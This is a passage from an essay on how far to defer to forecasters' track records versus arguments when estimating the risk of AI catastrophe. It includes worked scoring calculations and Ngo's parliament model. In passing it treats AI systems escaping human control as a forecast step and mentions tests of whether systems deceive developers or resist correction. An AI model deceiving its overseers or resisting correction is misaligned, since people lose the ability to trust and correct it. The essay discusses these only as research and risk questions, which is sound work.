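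A superforecaster may know less about AI than the reader does but be much better at weighing evidence. Giving the reader all of the same documents doesn't remove that advantage, because the reader can still weigh them badly. To replace the superforecaster's authority, the argument would have to include the weighing itself: which past events served as the base rate, how far each later fact moved the estimate, and why. Some of this can go on paper. The rest is a matter of knack, like the thirty years of experience in Yudkowsky's caveat, and there the record still counts. (Whether that knack extends to AI is disputed.)

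Elga also thinks that complete deference is rarely right. A listener who hears that a weather forecaster expects snow will expect snow too, but one who hears that she expects it to rain eggplants will decide that she has gone mad. So even a very deferential person uses their own view of the world to decide which opinions to adopt. This helps less with AI, because some people find a 1% risk estimate absurd and others find a 90% estimate absurd.

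### Whether a judgement replaces the evidence

Suppose a reader studies the arguments and concludes that the risk is high, then learns that a forecaster with an excellent record studied the same arguments and concluded that it is low. The reader could treat their own conclusion as one more forecast, from someone with no record, and defer to the forecaster. Or they could still give some weight to the arguments themselves.

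Weatherson (2009), in *Do Judgments Screen Evidence?*, examines the principle behind the first response, that once a person has formed a judgement from some evidence, the evidence adds nothing beyond the fact that they made that judgement. The principle is tempting because of an analogy with detective work. Fingerprints matter to a detective because they suggest that the suspect was at the scene, and once the detective knows that the suspect was there, the fingerprints add nothing. Evidence may likewise matter only because it leads to judgements, and add nothing once the judgement has been made.

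Weatherson argues that philosophers such as Elga, who want people to give an equally able person's opinion the same weight as their own, need this principle. Elga imagines two friends who are equally good at judging horse races and who disagree about which horse won. If one of them could reasonably be 70% sure of being right, that friend would also have gained some evidence of being the better judge merely by disagreeing, which Elga finds absurd. Weatherson replies that if the evidence about the race still counts, a friend who has read it correctly can use it to conclude that the other made a mistake. That evidence can break the tie even if the two judgements cancel out.

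Weatherson argues that the principle is false using the example of Helen, a doctor who has been on duty for twelve hours, a point at which doctors tend to be too cautious. Helen thinks that a patient in some discomfort probably needs a certain drug, but that the drug could do harm and that further tests would rule this out. If her judgement had replaced the evidence, she should correct it for the usual excess of caution and prescribe the drug at once. But her long shift doesn't weaken the medical evidence that the drug might be harmful, so skipping the tests would be terrible practice.

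The principle also leads to a regress. Helen's first judgement replaces the medical evidence, then a second judgement based on the first must replace the first, and so on until she has no evidence left. To avoid this, one could say that rational people make only those judgements they would keep after noticing they had made them. Weatherson tests this on a baseball forecaster who knows that they are slightly overconfident, so that when they say 75% the right figure is 73%. The same correction then applies to the 73%. It leaves only 0%, 50% and 100% unchanged, but a strong home team should get a probability between 50% and 100%.

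If Weatherson is right, a better record doesn't settle a disagreement by itself. A reader who has correctly followed a good argument may keep some confidence in its conclusion even when a forecaster with a good Brier score rejects it, though Weatherson allows that the disagreement may be a reason to hold it more tentatively. This doesn't prove Yudkowsky's principle, which is roughly the reverse claim, that evidence screens off judgements. Both principles could be false, with evidence and judgement each counting for something, as in the middle rows of the table above.

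Weatherson's clearest case for standing firm involves a much easier question than AI risk. Two people know that a basket holds two apples, two oranges and no other fruit. One thinks it holds four pieces of fruit and the other thinks five. The one who says four has no reason to give way. Weatherson contrasts this with complicated questions that have plausible, intricate arguments on each side. AI risk is plainly one of these, and Weatherson says experience with such questions suggests that some modesty and deference can prevent foolish errors.

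### What reasons can do that a number can't

A reader learns very little from a probability alone, even when the forecaster has superb judgement. Suppose C and D both put the risk of an AI catastrophe this century at 1%. C thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone builds systems powerful enough to cause one, a 20% chance that such systems would escape human control, and a 10% chance that people couldn't recover if they did. D's figures for the same steps are 5%, 80% and 25%. If somebody then builds such systems, C's estimate should rise to 2% and D's to 20%.

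A reader who knew the reasons behind the forecasts could work out both new figures without asking anyone, but one who knew only that two good forecasters said 1% couldn't tell whether the news called for a small change or an enormous one. In Elga's terms, the second reader would know P′(H) but need P′(H | X), which can't be worked out from P′(H) alone. The forecasters could issue new numbers if they were still available and willing.

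An estimate is also easier to correct when the forecaster gives reasons for it. If a researcher shows that C's 20% for loss of control should have been 60%, C's original total rises from 1% to 3%, and anyone else who relied on the same figure can make the same correction. Without the reasons, a critic of C's 1% can say only that it seems too low. This works only if C's figures actually produced the 1%. A forecaster may start with a total that feels right and choose the parts to fit it, in which case the parts are a poor guide to how the estimate should change with news.

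Bare numbers help even less when forecasters disagree. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, describes the usual rule for deferring, which is to adopt whatever probability the expert reports. If a weather app gives a 30% chance that a hurricane will hit London on Thursday, the user should believe 30%. The rule makes sense for a calibrated expert, and Roussos defends it for imperfect experts too, because a novice will usually do better by deferring than by keeping an uninformed first guess. But if one expert reports 1% and another reports 90%, the reader can't believe both, and Roussos concludes that a model of this kind can't resolve expert disagreement. The reader could weight the two forecasters by their records, or could compare their reasons and might find that most of the gap comes from a single premise.

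People who act on behalf of others can also use reasons to justify their decisions to them. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes weak deference, in which one treats an expert's inference as one piece of evidence, from strong deference, in which that inference replaces one's own deliberation. Ward argues that only weak deference is appropriate in a court, or anywhere else that people can publicly justify relying on experts. Governments deciding whether to restrict AI seem to be in that position. People who lose from the decision could fairly ask for the reasons behind a forecast, as well as the forecaster's name and Brier score.

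### Too little time and too little skill

One objection to judging the arguments themselves is that most people can't do it well. Watson (2025), in *Expert Authority and Objectivity*, argues that the public isn't equipped to judge disagreements between experts. Worsnip, in *Deference to Experts*, opens with the wide gap between expert and public opinion on climate change, vaccines and economics. He notes that rejecting established science has led to deaths, which is one reason commentators want people to defer more.

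A commenter on Yudkowsky's post made the objection more specific seventeen years later, arguing that popular cranks are good at debate and often explain things better than experts do. They are also practised at pointing to things that look like flaws to an untrained audience. Their listeners wrongly believe they know enough to follow the technical arguments. Since a single flaw can ruin an argument, someone who checks only part of it may miss that flaw. If so, people are bad at judging whether they meet Yudkowsky's requirement that Arthur be knowledgeable enough.

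People who favour judging the arguments can reply that choosing whom to trust also takes skill. Elga says the question of how far to defer to a dentist, a maths professor or a gossipy neighbour is as vast as the question of when evidence supports a hypothesis, and doesn't try to answer it. Scored records make the choice easier, but the reader still has to set λ.

The reader doesn't have to check every step, either. Suppose an argument has twenty steps and the reader examines five at random, as *Epistemic deference* suggests. If four steps are faulty, the reader has a 72% chance of finding at least one of them. If only one is faulty, the chance is 25%. Spot checks are therefore a decent way to catch a careless author, but they would probably miss a careful author's single fatal mistake, which is the case the commenter had in mind.

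For readers who overrate their own understanding, the same note mentions a stricter test. It counts people as knowing the full story only if they could pass an "Ideological Turing Test", which means stating the opposing view so well that its supporters would take them for one of their own. Most newcomers to AI risk would fail at first, and failing would at least tell them to lean more on other people. Checking is also work that people can share. Finding the flaw in an argument may take a specialist months, but understanding it afterwards often takes much less, provided that somebody publishes it. (Whether people do this less when they can defer to a good forecaster is a separate dispute, and so is whether hearing the other side's reasons changes forecasters' minds.)

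C and D differ most over whether anyone will build sufficiently powerful systems, at 50% against 5%. A reader with ten hours could spend them on that step, where there are published arguments and a good deal of evidence about AI progress, and defer to the forecasters on the other two.

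## The case that no record bears on AI catastrophe

A reader who defers on those two steps assumes that someone has shown skill at estimating them. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years above 10%. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, reports that Hubinger considers current risks low and was talking about a future without proper safeguards. Someone who trusts track records would look up Hubinger's past forecasts and choose a relevance factor, λ. Sceptics say that λ is zero on this question for everyone, including Hubinger.

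Narayanan and Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, make the fullest case for this in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They object to governments using forecasts of extinction, but not to people making them as an academic exercise or companies using them. They argue that a state that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons, so whoever supplies the probability must be able to explain it to a sceptic. They think a forecaster can do this in only three ways: from past cases, from a model, or by appeal to their own judgement.

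### Past cases, models and guesses

An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and the estimate might shift by 20% depending on which drivers count as similar. Choosing comparable cases is harder in politics. Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasters can still learn something from such comparisons, but think that AI extinction is much further from any precedent. People have tried comparing it to the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. They argue that none of these comparisons helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

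A good model can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. The closest equivalent for AI is estimates of the computing power a human-level system would need, which assume that it must do about as many calculations as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor call those assumptions far more tenuous than the ones used for asteroids, and the estimates don't bear on loss of control.

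Forecasters must then rely on judgement. In a 2022 tournament on existential risks, the median AI expert gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the 75th-percentile expert's estimate was at least 100 times the 25th-percentile superforecaster's. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' written reasons and found mostly the kind of speculation that anyone might offer.

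A forecaster who can't explain a number can still say "trust me, I've been right before". Suppose someone with a superb record on elections announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Narayanan and Kapoor wouldn't believe in the landing any more than before, because elections are too unlike it, and they think AI extinction is too unlike anything that people have forecast. (The example is a little unfair, since the election forecaster offers no evidence and most people who forecast AI risk offer some.)

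### How many questions it takes

Even if comparable questions existed, small probabilities would be hard to score. Suppose two forecasters answer the same series of questions, each about an event with a true chance of 1%. The first always says 1% and the second always says 3%. After each question, we multiply the odds that the first is the better forecaster by the probability the first gave to the actual outcome, divided by the probability the second gave it, as in the weighting formula with λ at 1. The logarithm of the odds therefore changes by the difference between their logarithmic scores.

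If the event happens, the ratio is 0.01/0.03, whose natural logarithm is −1.099. If it doesn't, the ratio is 0.99/0.97, whose logarithm is 0.0204. The expected gain per question is therefore

0.01 × (−1.099) + 0.99 × 0.0204 ≈ 0.0092

To move from even odds to odds of 20 to 1, the total has to reach ln 20, or about 3.00. At 0.0092 per question, that takes about 325 questions.

Now let the true chance be 50%, with one forecaster saying 50% and the other 70%. The two logarithms are −0.336 and 0.511, and the expected gain is

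0.5 × (−0.336) + 0.5 × 0.511 ≈ 0.087

so about 34 questions are enough. The same calculation for other pairs gives the following.

| True chance, which one forecaster gives | The other's forecast | Expected gain per question | Questions needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 0.087 | 34 |
| 10% | 30% | 0.116 | 26 |
| 1% | 3% | 0.0092 | 325 |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.0009 | 3,300 |

These are averages, and for rare events luck matters a lot. Among 325 events that each have a 1% chance, three or four should happen. If three do, the odds reach 26 to 1 in favour of the better forecaster. But there is about an 11% chance that six or more will happen, and with six the record slightly favours the worse forecaster. The questions also have to be independent, so thirty questions about the effects of a single pandemic provide less evidence than thirty unrelated ones.

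The number of questions needed also depends on the size of the disagreement. If the true chance were 1%, it would take only two questions on average to tell apart the opening pair, at 1% and 90%. But nobody has even two questions that resemble AI extinction closely enough.

Narayanan and Kapoor reach far larger numbers. They imagine a forecaster F who knows the true probability of every event, and a forecaster G who also knows it but never gives a forecast below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. They calculate that F and G would each need to make about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or about a trillion under the Brier score, for F to have a 95% chance of outscoring G. They conclude that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating very small risks.

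Much of that comes from the set-up. F and G answer different questions, so their luck on the 99% of questions where they would have agreed doesn't cancel out. If they answered the same questions, the number needed with the logarithmic score would fall to something like a hundred thousand, of which only one in a hundred would concern events with a chance below 1%. So an organiser who wrote a thousand or two questions about rare events, and put all of them to both forecasters, could probably expose G. That is still a great deal of work, and IARPA's tournament avoided rare events, so its records say little about small risks. (Short-run accuracy has also turned out to have almost no correlation with people's risk estimates, so weighting by it might not move the average much.)

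Narayanan and Kapoor also think that scoring pushes estimates up. Someone who gives 0% to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, so an unsure forecaster does best to announce a figure near the top of their range. For example, a forecaster who thinks the chance is equally likely to be 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000 should announce the average, about 0.5%. That is near the top of the range, but it is also how likely the forecaster should think the event is. Apart from forecasts of exactly zero, the logarithmic score doesn't favour exaggeration. When the true chance is 1%, saying 3% worsens the score by an average of 0.0092 a question, while saying a third of 1% worsens it by only 0.0043.

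### When experience teaches

A forecaster could have real skill that no scoring exercise has yet measured. Whether this is likely depends on how people acquire skill, which Kahneman and Klein examine in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Kahneman had spent his career documenting the errors of confident professionals, while Klein had spent his studying the successes of firefighters and nurses. They expected to disagree but mostly agreed. They concluded that an expert's intuition deserves trust if the environment is regular enough to contain reliable cues and the expert has had long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback.

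Nurses in neonatal intensive care can meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't say how. When researchers asked them about particular cases, they found that the nurses were using real cues, including some not yet in the medical literature. Stock pickers are in a much worse position, because if public information reliably showed that a share was cheap, its price would already have risen. Kahneman and Klein group long-term political forecasting with stock picking, as tasks whose outcomes are close to unpredictable. They also say that the cues for predicting loan defaults are weak, because defaults are rare.

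Expertise is also usually uneven. Weather forecasters predict rain better than hail, and auditors may be good with accounts but poor at spotting fraud. Experts can't tell from how confident they feel whether a question falls within their expertise. A superforecaster who does well on questions that close in four months may have no skill on questions that close in 2100, and an engineer who excels at training AI models may have no special insight into how governments would respond to a dangerous one.

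Kahneman and Klein's paper is about intuition, though, and a forecaster can also write out a calculation that others can check. They allow that statistical formulas sometimes find weak patterns that people miss. Their pessimism about forecasting politics rests on Tetlock's early study of long-range forecasts, and they wrote before later tournaments found lasting differences in skill at forecasting a few months ahead.

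The three steps that C and D used to reach 1% meet these conditions to very different degrees. Whether anyone will build sufficiently powerful systems depends partly on trends that forecasters can check every few months. METR, an independent evaluator, tracks the length of the coding tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long they take people. In 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects very fast progress, revised its forecasts because METR's trend had risen faster than the group had expected over the previous three to five months. But one of its forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo, also changed his estimate of the task length AI would have to manage before it could automate coding, cutting it from three years to one. He couldn't get that number from a trend line, and he changed it because a new model seemed impressive.

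The second step, whether such systems would escape human control, gets some feedback from experiments and incidents involving weaker systems. Much of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists is about how far that feedback applies to stronger systems. There is no feedback on the third step, whether people could recover.

### Deciding without a number

The most common reply is that a government can't avoid probabilities by refusing to state them. Suppose a safety measure costs 1 unit and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would do 1,000 units of damage. If *p* is the probability of the catastrophe without the measure, the expected benefit is *p* × 0.5 × 1,000, so the measure pays for itself if *p* is above 0.2%. A government that rejects it as too expensive is acting as if *p* were lower than that, even if no one has stated a number. The decision requires much less precision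 than a forecast does, since the measure is worthwhile whether *p* is 1% or 3%.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves have a rough scale in mind. When Lina Khan, who then chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, offered a 15% chance of doom as a sign of optimism, they remarked that this was about a thousand times what they would call optimistic, which implies a figure of about 0.015%. They also argue from track records when they say that anyone who must rely on the 2022 estimates should prefer the superforecasters' to the AI experts', because trained forecasters have done better than specialists in the past.

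They prefer policies that make sense whatever the risk is. They restated the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, where they wrote that AI risk probabilities "lack meaningful epistemic foundations" and that the effects of the policies are just as uncertain. Restricting who can build powerful AI, for instance, might make a catastrophe more likely by leaving everyone dependent on a few systems. They recommend what they call resilience: early warning systems, whistleblower protections, more research on risks, and better defences against attacks.

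Much of that list would help on almost any estimate of the risk. But the essay also cautiously recommends promoting competition and the open release of models, and concedes that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. Whether to accept that tradeoff depends on how likely such a system is. A commenter on the 2024 essay made the same point more generally, arguing that policies meant to help even when the risk is negligible should also help when it is high. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* likewise rejects labeling some risks "speculative" and giving them low priority.

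Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the two sides don't carry an equal burden of proof. They don't discuss why forecasters might underestimate the risk, because people are using high estimates, not low ones, to justify restrictions. This is a principle about when a state may limit freedom, and someone can accept it and still think the danger is large. Their position had changed little by May 2026, when an essay in their newsletter, which is also called *AI as Normal Technology*, said that precaution is sometimes warranted but that limits on what companies may release need a stronger justification when nobody has yet demonstrated the harm.

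Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a middle course between giving officials a single probability and giving them none. Lohn wants officials to ask experts how sure they are that AI will cause extinction, how sure they are that it won't, and how much they don't know. Imagine a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. Someone who goes only by the visible sides will put the chance of a star at one in three, which doesn't show that half the die is unseen. Similarly, an expert who gives AI extinction a 25% chance might be 25% sure that it will happen and 75% sure that it won't, or might be 0.1% sure that it will, 0.3% sure that it won't, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. With all three figures, officials could see how much a forecast could move with new evidence, but they would still have to settle on a threshold for a yes-or-no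 decision.

### Scoring the steps along the way

The other main reply is that people can build track records on the events that would come before a catastrophe. Hickman (2024), in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, argues against Narayanan and Kapoor that probabilities are useful for policy. Hickman works for the forecasting site Metaculus, and one claimed advantage of putting numbers on beliefs is that it shows who keeps getting AI progress right. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree about progress. They think someone who has predicted AI milestones well will probably keep doing so if the questions are clear. But they question what the milestones mean, because a system can pass graduate exams and still be unable to do a graduate's job.

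Sceptics can be scored this way too. The 2025 essay predicted that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 critique, argues that these predictions are already failing. That claim looks premature for forecasting, since the best AI systems on ForecastBench have roughly matched superforecasters but not meaningfully outperformed them.

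A scored question helps a reader choose between forecasters only if they disagree about it. Two people who give the same probabilities get the same scores, however many questions they answer. This matters in practice because the two camps share many short-run expectations. In Kapoor (2025), *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*, written with some of the people who expect very fast progress, both sides expected existing benchmarks to be largely solved by 2028 and AI to still fail at some routine real-world tasks through at least 2029. If both predictions come true, both camps will have good records, and a reader will be no closer to choosing between them.

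Agreeing on one step can even widen the disagreement about the total. Suppose C builds up an excellent record on AI capabilities, so D raises the first step from 5% to C's 50%. C's total stays at 1%, but D's rises from 1% to 10%. The totals now differ by a factor of ten because C and D still disagree about the remaining steps, which C's record doesn't cover.

### What this means for the arguments

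Much of the sceptical case against relying on track records also applies to judging the arguments directly. A reader who finds an argument for catastrophe convincing is relying on a sense of what a good argument looks like, and on this subject that sense has never had the kind of feedback that Kahneman and Klein require. Nobody has been able to read a hundred arguments about the end of civilisation and then find out which were right. So neither readers nor the experts whose endorsement they might rely on can measure how often they miss a flaw.

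The lack of precedents undermines a 0.01% estimate of the risk of catastrophe as well as a 90% one. Arguing that the danger is small because "nothing like this has ever happened" is itself an appeal to past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI would probably increase the risk also depends on a forecast about an unprecedented situation.

Still, some parts of an argument can be checked without waiting for the outcome. A reader can see whether the conclusion follows from the premises, and researchers can test whether today's systems deceive their developers or resist correction. Asteroid forecasts became credible in roughly this way, through evidence from small impacts and bomb tests. For AI, there is no agreed rule for extrapolating from small events to large ones, so a reader deciding how far to trust an argument could start by looking for the rule it uses.

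## The case for thinking independently and deferring in action

On the fourth view, people should use arguments to form and report their own opinions, and track records to decide how far to defer when they act. Someone who finds the case for catastrophe convincing, but knows that good forecasters don't, could say "the arguments seem strong to me" and still decide not to leave their job to work on AI safety.

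### Reporting one number and acting on another

According to the EA Forum, Anna Salamon and Steve Rayhawk suggested something like this in 2009, when they wanted people to keep their own impressions separate from beliefs that also draw on other people's. Michael Aird turned the idea into a set of habits in 2021. Aird tries to keep the two separate, to report the independent impression even when people with more expertise disagree, to say which of the two a statement expresses, and to base decisions on the all-things-considered view. For example, Aird's independent impression was that a dystopia from which humanity could never recover might be more likely than extinction. Few people who had studied such risks seemed to agree, so Aird moved towards the more common view when choosing what to research, but kept telling people the original impression.

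Reporting impressions makes it easier for other people to combine them. Suppose three people's impressions of some risk are 10%, 50% and 50%, which average 37%. If the second person hears the first and reports the average of their two impressions, the third will hear 10% and 30%, add their own 50%, and arrive at 30%. The first person's impression now has half of the weight and the second person's only a sixth. (Longer chains of deference can distort a group's opinion much more.)

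Katja Grace argued in 2017 that people should also keep track records for their impressions. Forming good impressions and combining other people's impressions well may be different skills, and a reader deciding how much to defer to each person mostly wants to know how good that person's own impressions are. But people tend to advertise their combined view, because they suspect that an impression nobody shares is wrong and will make them look bad.

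The distinction is harder to draw in practice. Robin Hanson, an economist, asked Salamon and Rayhawk whether something he had just looked up in an encyclopedia would count as his impression or his belief. Forecasters also anticipate each other's views. Someone inclined to say 20% might expect a colleague to say 60% and settle on 40% before the colleague speaks.

A less demanding habit is to say which part of an opinion is one's own. *Tools for deferring gracefully* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025) gives the example of a newcomer who says that AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) is hard. The newcomer could instead say that they haven't tried it themselves, but that every expert whose writing makes sense to them thinks it is hard. Listeners would then know that the newcomer has judged only whose writing makes sense. They could take their objections to the experts, or argue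 that those experts have often been wrong.

Benson-Tilsen regrets not having been open about deferring to Yudkowsky. When people asked in 2016 why Benson-Tilsen was working on decision theory, Benson-Tilsen gave a long argument about the design of AI systems. *The problem of graceful deference* says that a better answer would have been that Yudkowsky was working on it, that it seemed interesting, and that Benson-Tilsen knew some maths. Benson-Tilsen thinks people worried about AI put too much effort into technical research and too little into persuading the world not to build dangerous systems, partly because so many of them were following Yudkowsky. If they had said they were following him, critics could have examined his position instead of what looked like a consensus.

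Wei Dai, who had disagreed with Yudkowsky's strategy at the time, objected that people who meant to spend their careers on AI safety could have formed their own judgement first. Benson-Tilsen replied that mastering even one of the questions would take a career, and that the post was about how people still defer after trying to defer less. Both could be right. Mistakes are easier to trace when people admit they are deferring, but someone still has to look for them.

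### Whether the combined view should guide decisions

A commenter on Aird's post argued that people should act on their impressions too. Suppose 60 out of 100 researchers think one project is the most valuable and 40 prefer another. If they act on their impressions, both projects get staff roughly in proportion to their support. If they all adopt the same combined view and do whatever it ranks first, all 100 may end up on the first project. People also understand their own impressions in more detail than opinions they borrow. Someone who acts on a borrowed opinion may later learn that the person they borrowed it from thinks the action is useless.

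Aird replied that people differ in what they are good at. If Alice thinks project X matters most but would be much better at Y, and Bob thinks Y matters most but would be better at X, both may prefer to swap. A group can also share a combined view and still spread its members over several projects. Another commenter pointed out that this requires knowing what everyone else is already doing. Even an accurate estimate of the risk doesn't supply that information, so it isn't enough to decide what to do.

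### Combining recommendations instead of probabilities

In 2022, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher then at OpenAI, built a theory of deference around this gap. Ngo defines a worldview as an outlook, such as an ideology, a scientific paradigm or one person's perspective, whose implications can be worked out without consulting any other outlook. Ideally, a reader would merge all the plausible worldviews into one coherent picture. Ngo asks what to do when the reader lacks the time or understanding to do so.

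The usual method is to estimate each worldview's accuracy from its track record, average the probabilities question by question, and act on the averages. Ngo first objects that this loses the connections between answers. One adviser might think a student will probably get into MIT but regret going, while another thinks the student will probably be rejected but would love it there. To put numbers on Ngo's example, if the first adviser gives a 90% chance of getting in and a 10% chance of being glad to have gone, and the second gives 10% and 90%, each puts the chance of both at 9%. Averaging the questions separately gives 50% for each, and so a 25% chance of both, which is far higher than either adviser's estimate.

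The mistake can also go the other way. In another of Ngo's examples, a person gives their own novel plan a 90% chance of earning $1,000, while experts give it a 10% chance of earning $100. Averaging each figure first values the plan at 50% of $550, or $275. But the person values it at $900 and the experts at $10, and those average $455. For two equally trusted advisers who give *a*₁ and *a*₂ for the first quantity and *b*₁ and *b*₂ for the second, the average of their finished estimates is

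(average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + ½(*a*₁ − *a*₂) × ½(*b*₁ − *b*₂)

and averaging question by question leaves out the last term. In the MIT case that term is 0.4 × (−0.4), or −0.16, and in the other it is 0.4 × $450, or $180.

The same thing happens with C and D, the two forecasters who both reached 1% for an AI catastrophe but gave different probabilities for the steps leading to it. Averaging their probabilities for each of the three steps gives 27.5%, 50% and 17.5%, which multiply to 2.4%. A reader who deferred to both forecasters equally on each step would get a total more than twice the 1% that both of them accept.

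One critic answered Ngo that ordinary probability already deals with this. Someone deciding whether to dig up a buried object, which might be treasure or a boulder, can multiply the chance that it is treasure by the chance of getting it out if it is treasure, and then by the treasure's value. This fixes the arithmetic, as does averaging only the advisers' finished estimates. But Ngo separately objects to averaging those estimates, because people with different values may have no common unit in which to compare them, and an adviser who thinks the stakes are astronomically high can outweigh everyone else even with a tiny deference weight.

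Ngo would therefore combine the worldviews later. The reader estimates how useful each worldview's advice is, then works out what someone who fully accepted that worldview would do and which decisions they would care about most. The reader then looks for a compromise. This can be pictured as a parliament with a delegate for every worldview. Delegates have votes in proportion to their weights and can spread them over courses of action. Each course's chance of being chosen is its share of the votes. Delegates will often do better by trading votes than by voting only for their favourites.

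### A case where the two methods disagree

Suppose a funder can make one grant and trusts two worldviews equally. In one, the danger is that a very powerful system suddenly escapes control, while in the other it is that failures gradually build up in ordinary systems. The table gives the chance that a grant would prevent a catastrophe under each worldview.

| Grant | First worldview | Second worldview | Average |
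|---|---|---|---|
| Research on controlling very powerful systems | 1% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Campaign for stricter rules on current systems | 0% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Independent testing of new models | 0.8% | 0.18% | 0.49% |

Averaging narrowly favours the research. In the parliament, if each delegate votes for their favourite, the result is a coin toss between the research and the campaign. The first delegate values that coin toss at 0.5% and testing at 0.8%, and the second values them at 0.1% and 0.18%, so both would rather agree on testing.

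The methods also respond differently to changes in the weights. With averaging, testing ranks above the research once the first worldview's weight drops below about 47%. With bargaining, both delegates prefer testing to a weighted draw whenever that weight is between 10% and 80%. A funder who can't tell whether the right weight is 40% or 60% would have to keep investigating if they used averaging, but not if they used bargaining.

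Someone who believes in averaging can fairly reply that, if the weights are the chances that each worldview is right, the bargain gives up 0.01 percentage points for nothing. That reply holds only if both columns measure the same harm. If the second column measured a different harm, such as a permanent loss of political freedom, the funder would have to decide how bad one is relative to the other. If the funder counted the second harm as 100 times worse, averaging would favor the campaign. The delegates would still agree on testing, since neither has to accept the other's measure of harm.

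The example favours Ngo because a good compromise exists. If the only options were the research and the campaign, the parliament would have to rely on its coin toss. Ngo replies that real decisions usually offer many options, and that a funder can often split a budget, with the first half achieving much more than half of what the whole would. Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder, says it faces this kind of problem because it finds several worldviews plausible and some of them favour grants that look poor on others. Ngo also admits that ideal delegates would have to understand each other very well, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary, and that they might make threats or misstate their priorities. He responds that people are already fairly good at making simple compromises in good faith.

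### Predictions as a stand-in for advice

Ngo argues that readers need good advice, and that a good predictive record is only a proxy for it. In principle, he would weight people by how well their past recommendations would have worked out for someone in the reader's position. His example is Ray Kurzweil, the futurist known for forecasts based on the growth of computing power. Suppose, for the sake of argument, that Kurzweil foresaw that computing power would drive AI progress because he thinks everything is predetermined and individuals can't affect the future. He would deserve a high score for the forecast, but he might have no idea which policies make a difference.

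A forecaster with a poor score can also give good advice. Someone who gives nanotechnology a 90% chance of working within a decade, when 50% would be right, will probably recommend the same research as they would at 50%. Conversely, someone who rejects every extreme claim will be right nearly every time but may miss the one that mattered. So Ngo would give more credit for predictions that were novel and right in direction than for precise calibration. He suspects that some of the best-calibrated people report everyone's combined opinion and have little understanding of their own.

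Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, thought the imaginary Kurzweil needed no special treatment. If Kurzweil has no preference among policies, his delegate won't vote, however many votes his forecasts have earned him. Ngo answered that if Kurzweil came to prefer one policy even slightly, all of those votes would suddenly go to it, though he conceded that the other delegates might win them over by offering little in return.

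They also disagreed about which proxy to use. Shah rated beliefs 5 out of 10 for how easy they are to evaluate and 3 out of 10 for how closely they track an adviser's future impact. He rated past recommendations 1 for ease and 7 for tracking impact. Ngo thought past recommendations weren't that hard to judge, and that the coherence of someone's worldview deserved a 5 as a guide to impact, where Shah had given it a 2. These ratings are guesses, but Shah seems right that newcomers would find beliefs easier to evaluate than past recommendations. Anyone can look up whether a forecast came true, but to judge old advice they have to work out what would have happened if people had, or hadn't, followed it.

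### Does a factor of two matter?

Ngo and Shah argued in the comments on Garfinkel's post about Yudkowsky. Garfinkel wanted readers to give Yudkowsky's views no more weight than those of other capable people who had studied AI risk. Ngo preferred to correct Yudkowsky's worldview for overconfidence and then give it a large weight. He argued that the choice makes less difference in practice than it seems to.

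His example was a hypothetical organisation, suggested by Shah, that would try to fix Yudkowsky's health problems so that he could do more research. Ngo assumed that its value depends mainly on whether a few of Yudkowsky's key claims are right. Suppose Yudkowsky is 90% sure of them, while Ngo and every other researcher give them 10%. Someone who ignores Yudkowsky will say 0.10. Someone who halves Yudkowsky's confidence to 45%, and gives it 30% of the weight, will say

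0.3 × 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.205

which is about twice as much. (Without the halving it would be 0.34.) Ngo thought that a factor of two is negligible when funding work as uncertain as AI alignment, and should rarely turn a yes into a no.

Shah called this a crazy way to estimate cost-effectiveness. It was like asking two people how likely it is that supporters of deworming charities are right, hearing 70% and 50%, and concluding that deworming can't be more than 1.4 times as valuable to one of them as to the other. He thought that he and Yudkowsky disagreed by far more than that about what to do. If someone gave a newcomer a representative set of alignment papers, Shah guessed that Yudkowsky would put the chance of their helping the newcomer become an effective researcher below 1%, while he would put it above 50%. On the health organisation, he guessed that Yudkowsky would value it at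 about 1,000 times all other alignment work, whereas he would value it at between a tenth and a hundredth of that work. (Ngo found the 1,000 uncharitable, and Shah acknowledged that he had the underlying figures second-hand.)

Ngo and Shah hold different things fixed in their calculations. Ngo considers one action, fixes how much good it would do if Yudkowsky is right, and changes only the probability that he is. Since that probability starts at 10% and can't pass 100%, the estimate can rise at most tenfold. Shah compares two actions and lets the advisers disagree by any amount about how much good each would do. He also compares following Yudkowsky completely with following himself completely, while Ngo gives Yudkowsky only part of the weight.

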